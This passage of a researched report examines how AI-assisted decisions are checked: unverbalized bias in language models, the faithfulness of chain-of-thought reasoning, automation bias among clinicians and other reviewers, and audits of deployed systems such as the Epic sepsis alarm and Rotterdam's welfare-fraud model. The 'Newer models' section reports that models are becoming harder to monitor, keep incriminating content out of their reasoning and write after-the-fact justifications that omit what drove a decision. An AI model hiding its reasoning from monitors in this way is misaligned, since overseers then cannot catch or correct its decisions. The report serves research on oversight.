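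The effects are also small. A shift of 3.4 points changes 34 decisions in every 1,000, which matters to a bank with 100,000 applicants, but an official who reads 50 would not notice it. Arcuschin and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because strict tests discard borderline cases. This suggests that they missed some biases, but not that the reported sizes are too low, since an effect is more likely to pass a strict test when chance has enlarged it. About a third of the paper's confidence intervals include zero, but the intervals are too wide because the method used to calculate them ignores the pairing. When the researchers ran the loan task five times on Gemma 3 12B, they found a gender bias every time but an ethnic bias only twice.

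The decisions in these tests were also simulated, so no one lost a loan or an interview. Software generated the loan and admissions applications, including one from a janitor earning $156,564, and a model may treat such odd applications differently from ordinary ones. The résumés were all for one kind of job at one employer. A company that uses a language model for real decisions may also give it different instructions or have staff check its answers.

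The search can find only factors that the first language model proposes and the second can change without changing others. The quality check removed 235 of 556 factors. It rejected one test of age because making a candidate seem older also gave him a longer career, and a test of elite universities because the rewriting also changed the level of the degree. Age discrimination is an obvious thing to look for in hiring, but it is hard to write pairs of candidates who differ only in age.

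### When the text has to carry the work

A model could make all these decisions without writing anything. For harder tasks, reading the model's reasoning may work better. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx which suggests that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well. A model can do only a limited amount of calculation before each word it writes. If a problem needs more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and build on them, and a reviewer can read those results too. Karvonen and Marks also distinguish between tasks that need written reasoning and tasks that don't. Screening a résumé doesn't need it, so a model can reach its decision first and then write a plausible justification.

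Arcuschin and colleagues point out that even necessary text can leave out a reason for the decision. Suppose a model has to add up an applicant's payments on six debts before it can judge whether she can afford a seventh. It may need to write out the sum, which a reviewer could check. But it can then decide whether the total is too high without writing anything more, and her religion could influence that decision. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites a finding by Boppana and colleagues that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

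Another objection, this one to the test itself, is that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Zaman and Srivastava argue this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), and Exame reports that they showed a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the texts that had failed for not mentioning the hint counted as faithful by other measures.

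The janitor's case shows how both sides could be right. The suspicion of fraud may have led the model to reject him. If so, the text is faithful in the sense that deleting the suspicion from it would have changed the decision. But the text omits that the model suspected fraud when the application called him Caucasian and not when it called him African American, which he would need to know to challenge the decision. The paired test is more useful for checking what evidence a decision used.

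### Newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and more recent evidence suggests that reading a model's chain of thought is becoming less reliable. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) said the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. The accompanying technical document calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

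OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) looks at the causes by measuring how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. Models that are better at predicting text in their basic training reason better without written steps, and later training can increase their control over the text. The researchers call both measures imperfect stand-ins, but expect more capable models to be harder to monitor. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a similar trend in the institute's own tests.

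These findings don't show that newer models have more unverbalized biases in hiring or lending. OpenAI was mainly concerned with sabotage and other misconduct, and much of its evidence comes from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. But if a model's written reasoning is most informative when the model needs it to do the task, then there is less reason to trust that reasoning on each task the model learns to do without it.

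Developers may be able to restore some of the lost openness through training. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's output. It improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that methods of this kind improve one measure of faithfulness and that the gains may not carry over to others. The text that accused the janitor of possible fraud would already score well on Bakker and Anwar's measure, because readers could predict the rejection from it.

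## Experiments with people who review AI decisions

If a real bank had received the janitor's application, a loan officer might have reviewed the model's refusal before it went out. Many rules on automated decisions depend on a reviewer like her noticing bad evidence and overruling the software. The American regulator of medical software has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Researchers test whether reviewers catch errors by giving them advice known to be wrong and counting how often they follow it.

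### Clinicians and a model that judged age

Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read nine *vignettes*, or short case descriptions, about patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged separately whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The first two vignettes had no AI predictions, and the clinicians got 73% of their judgments on these right. The next six included a model's predictions, and the last included the opinion of an imaginary colleague.

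Some of the models were reasonably accurate. The researchers had deliberately biased others, including one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. They also assigned 226 of the clinicians at random to see a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used, while the other 231 saw only its predictions. For the model that relied on age, the heatmap highlighted signs of low bone density instead of the lungs. MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* gives the results:

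| What the clinicians saw | Change from the 73% baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Accurate model, no heatmap | +2.9 |
| Accurate model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy to about 62%. Heatmaps recovered only about two percentage points of the loss, which Healthcare Dive describes as a nonsignificant improvement. Without heatmaps, most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients didn't have.

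The earlier experiments with planted cues tested whether an explanation reveals a false cue. Here the heatmaps did reveal it, and the clinicians still followed the advice. Jabbour told MDedge that her team had meant the explanations to be obvious and had expected clinicians to stop relying on the biased models. The clinicians may have kept following the advice because a highlight in an odd place does not prove an error. The model that could tell a person's sex from a retinal photograph was using something no clinician could name, and it was usually right. A doctor who sees the ribs highlighted has to decide whether the model is using a valid sign she doesn't know about or an irrelevant part of the image.

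The study was a web survey, and its participants were younger than average. Specialists who work with images all day might have read the heatmaps better, but heatmaps also added little in an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons, described in the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026). The neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. A model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, a further increase that could be due to chance.

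### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Rudin's alternative to post hoc explanations such as heatmaps was a model that people can read in full. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether reading a model helps people correct it. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for, with the help of a simple formula. One version used two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and another used eight. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment, but some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions.

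The formula does not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The bathrooms alone added $1,050,000 to its predicted price, so a participant who noticed the odd layout had good reason to estimate a price well below the prediction.

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what price it would produce. But on the unusual apartment, participants who could see a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. The difference disappeared in the third, where participants wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they learned there was a model.

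Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they told some participants in a red message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who didn't get the message, those who saw the formula again made worse estimates. The message improved everyone's estimates on average, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference among those who got it.

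These participants were lay people with no money at stake in the price, using one simple model. The result does not refute Rudin, whose argument concerns people with time to study a rule, such as a defence lawyer preparing a case. The researchers, who did have that time, knew which apartment to invent because they could see the weight the formula gave to bathrooms, and they say finding such a case would have been harder with a black box. A readable model may therefore help someone designing a test more than someone working through a queue of cases.

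### Fact-checking with the documents at hand

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. In the experiment, 208 people recruited online reviewed a language model's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. The model judged each claim true or false and gave a percentage for its certainty. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants had five minutes to choose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

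One group saw only the verdict and the certainty. Another also saw an explanation that cited the passages supporting the verdict, and a third saw which passages had raised or lowered the model's certainty. All three groups could open the two documents the model had used.

| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
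| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the verdicts, so the experiment found no sign that explanations made people rely more on wrong advice. With about 70 people in each group, however, it could have missed a small effect. Earlier fact-checking studies, by contrast, had found that fluent explanations could persuade people of false conclusions.

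Warren and colleagues think access to the documents protected their participants. All but three people opened at least one document, whereas only 10% to 28% of people clicked in earlier studies that offered links to outside pages. But the experiment can't show what the documents contributed, because every group had access to them. People who received an explanation were less likely to open every document, so the explanations seem to have replaced some of the checking.

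The clinicians in Jabbour's study also had evidence, including the X-ray and laboratory results, but they could not use it to check the model's advice as easily as the participants judging the windmill claim could. A participant who read that a document contradicted the claim could open it, find that a well-placed windmill may take three years or less to generate the energy used to build it, and reach her own verdict without trusting the model. A clinician shown a heatmap over the ribs has nothing comparable to look up. To check the prediction, she has to diagnose the patient herself, which clinicians got wrong about a quarter of the time, and then prefer her own judgment to the model's. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, similarly reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify independently.

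This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two experiments also differed in the task, the participants' expertise and the choices available. A direct test would give some reviewers the evidence and withhold it from others on the same cases. Reviewers who can open a document may also still be unable to judge it. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants thought a document was reliable because it contained statistics. Even though they could open the documents with one click, people accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts.

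### Doctors who consult language models

Doctors increasingly get advice from language models, which can argue for a diagnosis in writing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years' experience, each diagnosed 20 real cases from scans and short descriptions. A control group had no AI advice. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those given little or no explanation.

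Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the model's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct its errors, but their other figures give little support for this. When both the diagnosis and the argument for it were wrong, 30.4% of the radiologists' diagnoses matched the model's, compared with 30.6% when the plain diagnosis and the little explanation given with it were both wrong. The model also did slightly better when it reasoned step by step, getting 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. When the researchers kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step argument had no significant effect, although they point out that this removed cases in which the model's help mattered most. The benefit may have come from better advice, or from radiologists accepting more of the good advice.

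The list of five diagnoses did worst. When its first entry was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the reasons given were correct. These comparisons are rough because each format failed on only four to seven cases, which were not always the same ones. A radiologist may also reach the same wrong diagnosis without the AI's help.

Training people to use AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes for six clinical vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those physicians scored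 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, against 90.5%.

Using ChatGPT's recommendations was optional, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants used them. The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which flawed advice was worse than none.

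A later trial tried to make such physicians more selective. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was an average of ratings from three language models of different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true effect plausibly lies between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

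The traffic light, somewhat like the red message about bathrooms, directs the reviewer's attention to the cases that need it. It depends on the other models detecting the error, which may be easy when a researcher has inserted a clinically significant mistake into otherwise sound advice. But if all the models had learned the same misleading pattern from their training data, the light could be green for a wrong diagnosis, and physicians might question that diagnosis less than they would without the light.

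### Why reviewers follow wrong advice

Researchers first described automation bias among pilots and later found it in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the clearest measurement, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the experimenters had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

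Yet reviewers also reject good advice. On ordinary apartments, the participants in Poursabzi-Sangdeh's experiments would have done better by copying the model than by adjusting its predictions. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed vignettes with or without access to a language model. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, but the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Reviewers therefore need some way to tell which advice is wrong, because telling them to be more sceptical might only make them reject more good advice along with the bad.

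The tendency may not be specific to machines either. In one of the apartment experiments, participants who saw the black-box predictions labeled "Human Expert" followed them about as closely as other participants followed the model.

Lack of time probably makes checking less likely. The protocol of the trial in Pakistan, *Trust or Verify?*, mentions long shifts, overconfidence in technology and the diffusion of responsibility, in which each person assumes that someone else is checking. MedPath's copy of the trial's registration adds time constraints and financial incentives that reward speed. None of the trials described here gave some reviewers more time than others, so they don't measure the effect. The pilot sessions for *Show me the evidence* provide a little evidence. The first three participants had no time limit, and they often concentrated on the documents and ignored the model's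 verdicts and explanations. The researchers then imposed the five-minute limit and changed the question, partly so that participants would pay attention to the AI.

A fluent explanation can also make a wrong answer seem well supported. The radiologists' experience with lists of diagnoses is consistent with this, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it found had not directly tested whether fluent language makes automation bias worse. The problem is probably worst when the reader has only the explanation. The reviewers in these experiments could at least see the scan, the apartment's details or the documents. An official who receives a risk score and a one-sentence justification without the case file can judge only whether the justification sounds reasonable.

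It is hard to say whether reviewers do better or worse at work than in these experiments. A doctor judging a vignette can't order another test or ask the patient a follow-up question, and nobody suffers if she is wrong. Most of the experiments gave each reviewer a few dozen cases at most, and some used lay people instead of professionals. Reviewers at work may take more care and learn over months where a system fails. But the researchers made errors common so they could measure how people responded to them. The advice was wrong for half of the fact-checking claims. At work, errors may be so rare, as with the X-ray model at its first hospital, that a reviewer stops looking for them.

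### Green's objection to human-oversight policies

Ben Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that requiring a reviewer can do harm. He examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found that people can't do the job the policies give them. He also found that the policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial systems, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. Agencies and vendors can then avoid responsibility for harm the systems cause, while the public has a false sense of security. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan.

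The best reply is that imperfect reviewers still catch errors, and agencies can help them catch more. Suppose a model gives 1,000 verdicts, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers behave like the average participant in *Show me the evidence*. They would accept about 18 of the wrong verdicts and send 32 back for more research. Among the verdicts they accepted, the error rate would fall from 5% to 2.5%. They would also send back about 252 correct verdicts, which is expensive, but an agency might accept the expense when a mistake means that someone loses her benefits. The agency could also ask reviewers for their own judgment first, warn them about unusual cases and show them the original records. The experiments give some support to the first two measures. A reviewer can also consider evidence that the software doesn't use, such as the neurologist's testimony about the defendant's tumour.

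Green could accept most of this, since he asks for evidence that a form of oversight works, not for people to be removed from decisions. The remaining dispute is over whether an agency may introduce a system first and improve its reviewers later. The experiments support Green on this point, because so many reasonable safeguards did little in tests. For example, the clinicians had heatmaps that showed the fault, and the physicians in Pakistan had been taught to evaluate AI output.

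Better conditions also can't help a reviewer find faults that no single case reveals, such as a poorly chosen label or a small preference for applicants of one religion. Someone has to look for those across many cases, and if the agency treats a caseworker's signature as proof that its system is sound, it may never assign anyone to do it.

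## Investigations of systems in use

By comparing thousands of decisions, investigators have found faults in deployed systems that no single case file would reveal. The faults they could find depended on what they could access, which ranged from a list of scores to the model itself.

### What an investigator can get

| Access | What the investigator has | What she could learn about a bank's loan model |
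|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Past decisions about real people, perhaps matched with what happened later | Whether refusals or errors are more common in one group |
| Queries | The chance to submit cases of her own | Whether changing one entry changes the decision |
| Data and documents | Training records, the choice of label, internal tests, contracts | What the bank trained the model to predict, and from whose records |
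| Model internals | The numbers inside the model, its activity on each case, and permission to retrain it | Whether the model represents an applicant's religion internally |

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of access: *black-box access* is the ability to submit queries, *white-box access* is full access to the internals, and *outside-the-box access* is access to data and documents. An investigator can have one without the others. For example, she may hold the contract and the training data but be unable to run the model.

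### Health costs in place of health needs

Many American hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, companies apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used of these tools.

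They worked with a large teaching hospital that held the software's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the programme automatically. For those above the 55th, the hospital asked their doctors to consider enrolling them. The researchers matched the scores with diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims, and asked whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally ill. If R is the score and H a measure of later health, an unbiased score satisfies

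E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White].

Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The software did not use race. It used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs for the next year. When the researchers compared costs instead of health, Black and White patients with the same score nearly matched. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. An auditor who tested the software only against the costs it was built to predict would therefore have found almost nothing wrong.

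Cost was a misleading measure of need because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including difficulty with transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Patients who receive less care cost less, and the software treated lower cost as lower need.

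The researchers could have shown from the scores and medical records alone that Black patients were sicker at the same score, but they could only have guessed at the cause. They could explain the gap because they also knew the inputs and the label, and they did not have to follow the calculation inside the model.

To see how much the label mattered, they trained three new models in the same way on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome to predict. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

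| Label | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the high-risk group, and that group still accounted for most of the spending that the cost model had captured. The paper's abstract reports a larger rise, from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black ones based on their actual health, data that no model could have had in advance.

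Doctors did little to correct the software. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, a difference that chance could explain. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the finding. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted costs cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The fix needed no new statistical method, but someone had to notice that costs were the wrong target. A count of diagnosed conditions is also imperfect, because patients who rarely see a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses.

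### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with electronic records, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model without being able to see its formula.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores from Epic's model with the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A co-author, summarizing the paper, called this substantially worse than Epic had reported. According to a later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12%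 of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 7% of stays, so 1,000 stays would include about 70 cases. The model would flag about 23 of them, along with roughly 170 patients who didn't have sepsis.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Much of the disagreement was about how to identify sepsis cases. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it relied on billing codes to identify sepsis. He considered that definition too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. The company and the hospital could therefore both report their results honestly and reach opposite conclusions.

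The Michigan team could match the alarm's outputs with patient outcomes, which was enough to show that it performed badly, but explaining why was harder. A follow-up, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), lists three likely causes: the training label, poor transfer between hospitals, and the use of antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alarm that relies on the order may give her no new information.

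Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed these criticisms and that each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. The 2026 study tested both versions on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems:

| | Original model | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, from the worst site to the best | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis, when the model catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

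The second version did better everywhere, but staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within 12 hours. Its scores also mean different things in different places, so to catch 60% of cases, one health system had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37. In the first hour of care, the model can't make a reliable prediction without a blood count, and at Michigan this excluded 30% of sepsis cases from the test.

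The study has a weakness that is hard to avoid with a system in use. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alarm may prompt those orders, which could make the model look more accurate than it is. Sepsis rates did not change after the new version was introduced, which suggests that this effect was small. The researchers did not measure whether the alarms saved lives.

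Epic reported that by August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version and more than 100 organisations were still using the original. Wong and colleagues cite a video call with Epic's staff as the source for the company's own test results. A hospital that wants to know how the alarm performs on its patients has to do its own study.

### Rotterdam's model for welfare fraud

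From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version. The non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED used freedom-of-information law to obtain the model and its training data, and published their findings in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023).

The model scored people on 315 inputs. Some were administrative facts, while others were personal or subjective, such as the length of someone's last relationship or a caseworker's impression of them. The journalists could run the model themselves, changing one characteristic of a person to see how the score changed. They found that it discriminated by gender and ethnicity. Ethnicity was not an input, but the model used a person's command of Dutch, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. They also reported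 that the model was little better than random selection at finding fraud.

The list of inputs would have shown an outsider only that the city used gender and language. Querying the model showed whether either raised a score, and by how much. The training data showed, as queries could not, that the model was trained on records of people the city had already investigated. If caseworkers had scrutinized migrants or single mothers more closely in the past, the records would contain more discovered violations by those groups, whether or not they broke the rules more often.

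Reconstructing the model in this way shows how it responds to a characteristic, but finding out how many people the city investigated because of that characteristic would require rerunning the scores of everyone on the city's lists. The city had paused the system after a critical outside review, two years before the journalists published.

### Amsterdam's attempt to do better

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with a system called Smart Check, which flagged welfare applications for further investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported on it in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025). The city let the journalists study the model and the city's own evaluations.

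The developers followed much of the advice in the literature. They left out gender, nationality and age, and used only 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and earlier benefit claims. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a readable model of the same family as the one in which the asthma rule was visible. They also tested for bias before using the model on anyone. An early version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones, so the team reweighted the past cases in the training data until the gap largely disappeared.

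In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often than others. It also flagged more people than the city had hoped and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project.

The model's readability did not prevent this. Anyone could inspect the curve for each characteristic, but the curves could not show how errors would be distributed among next year's applicants. Reweighting balances errors in the records of people the city investigated in the past, and new applicants may differ from them. Chance may also have contributed, because a short trial wrongly flags few people in any one group. The pilot revealed the problem while the city could still withdraw. This supports Kroll's emphasis on validation, provided the validation takes place where the system will be used.

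Some people objected to more than the errors. An advisory council that included benefit recipients had opposed the project from early on because it did not want the city to treat applicants as suspects, an objection that a fairer model would not have answered.

### Medicare's pilot and the suit for its records

The investigators in these cases had scores, models or the owners' cooperation, but outsiders examining a new American programme have had far less to work with. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs public health insurance for older and disabled Americans, began a six-year pilot called WISeR in six states. For certain services, such as spinal injections for pain and skin substitutes for wounds, doctors must now request approval before treatment or face a review before payment. A different technology company in each state uses AI to assess the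 requests.

CMS had reason to look at these services. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that spending on skin substitutes had risen by nearly 700% in two years, which federal inspectors took as a sign of possible fraud. CMS says a licensed clinician makes every recommendation not to pay, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, quotes the company that handles requests in Texas as saying it uses its technology only to automate approvals. But if software approves the easy requests, a clinician knows that it did not approve any of the requests she sees, and experiments with reviewers suggest that this could influence her.

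In January the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, asked CMS for its agreements with the companies and for any tests of accuracy or bias. CMS allegedly failed to answer the request, according to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, and EFF sued in March. In its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026), EFF asks a court only to order the release of the records, not to stop the pilot.

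By the autumn EFF had received about 1,800 pages of records, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. They show that within three months CMS had asked at least four of the six companies for information or for plans to correct problems, which included late responses, technical failures and poor communication with doctors. The records also show that the companies earn money on requests they deny, unless an appeal reverses the denial. EFF found that a low score for accuracy and timeliness reduces their payment by only 5% to 10%.

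These documents show an incentive to deny care, which nobody could have discovered by running test cases through the software. They don't show that the incentive changed any decision. EFF says it is still unclear whether the pilot has safeguards against bias or wrongful denials.

Approval rates don't settle the matter either. Federal and company officials estimated that 62% of requests in Texas succeeded at the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. EFF's complaint contrasts this with about 92% in the private plans that many Medicare patients choose, according to the law firm's summary on Mondaq. But CMS picked these services because it suspected misuse, so even careful reviewers would likely approve a smaller share of requests. Some first refusals may also be due to missing paperwork.

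Neprash and Barnett measured one effect from outside by comparing the change in the six states with the change in the rest of the country, so that a national trend would cancel out. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that spinal injections fell by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5% in the first six months. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. To find out, someone would have to review the medical files behind a sample of refusals and count the patients whose doctors never applied for authorization.

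The pilot's future is uncertain. National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) reports that a House of Representatives committee voted in June to bar CMS from spending federal money on it. A committee vote alone does not change the law, and the approval requirement was still in force in the autumn.

### Software that shapes the case record

EFF can sue for records because CMS has them. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes a harder problem, in which software may keep some reasoning from ever entering the record.

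The US Social Security Administration requires its examiners to use a program called eCAT when they first decide a disability claim. The program takes them through the five steps that the regulations prescribe, with set questions and required fields. It then generates a standard explanation of the decision, which judges read if the claimant appeals. Talbert argues that if the law permits a line of reasoning but the screens give examiners no practical way to follow it, the explanation won't contain it. A judge would see no sign that anything was missing, and might assume that the examiner had considered that reasoning and found it irrelevant.

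In Talbert's example, the agency altered its eCAT software instead of amending its regulations, so that examiners could no longer mistakenly base a decision on a particular medical-vocational rule. This shows that a software setting can control how officials apply a regulation across all cases. It is weaker evidence of harm, because the agency meant to prevent errors and Talbert doesn't identify claimants who lost benefits as a result.

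Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk tool to help decide whether to detain people. The agency removed "release" from the tool's possible recommendations, and Talbert cites a study that estimated that the change cut releases by half. Outsiders could detect this in the outcomes. If a program only makes an argument awkward to enter, the number of approvals may barely change, and an investigator would need to see the old and new screens to know what to look for.

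Talbert wants agencies to disclose such design features, though not the source code, and to consult the public before making changes that substantially affect decisions. He limits this to mandatory systems that restrict lawful reasoning and feed the official record, because he accepts that agencies need to organise their work. The evidence from these systems is inscrutable even if every line of the program is simple, because the person checking the decision does not know that the program left something out.

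### Whether queries are enough

Companies have usually given outside auditors little more than the ability to query a system. Casper and colleagues argue that this is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and she chooses them based on her own ideas about what might go wrong. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can prove that a fault is absent. A developer who knows the test cases can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the fault.

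Access to a model's internals gives auditors a different kind of evidence than queries do. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users according to their politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot can report only that she found no flattery in the conversations she tried. With access to the internals, she can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't responding to users' politics in any conversation. If it succeeds, that doesn't show that the model is responding to them, because a model can represent a fact without using it, as with race in the X-ray networks.

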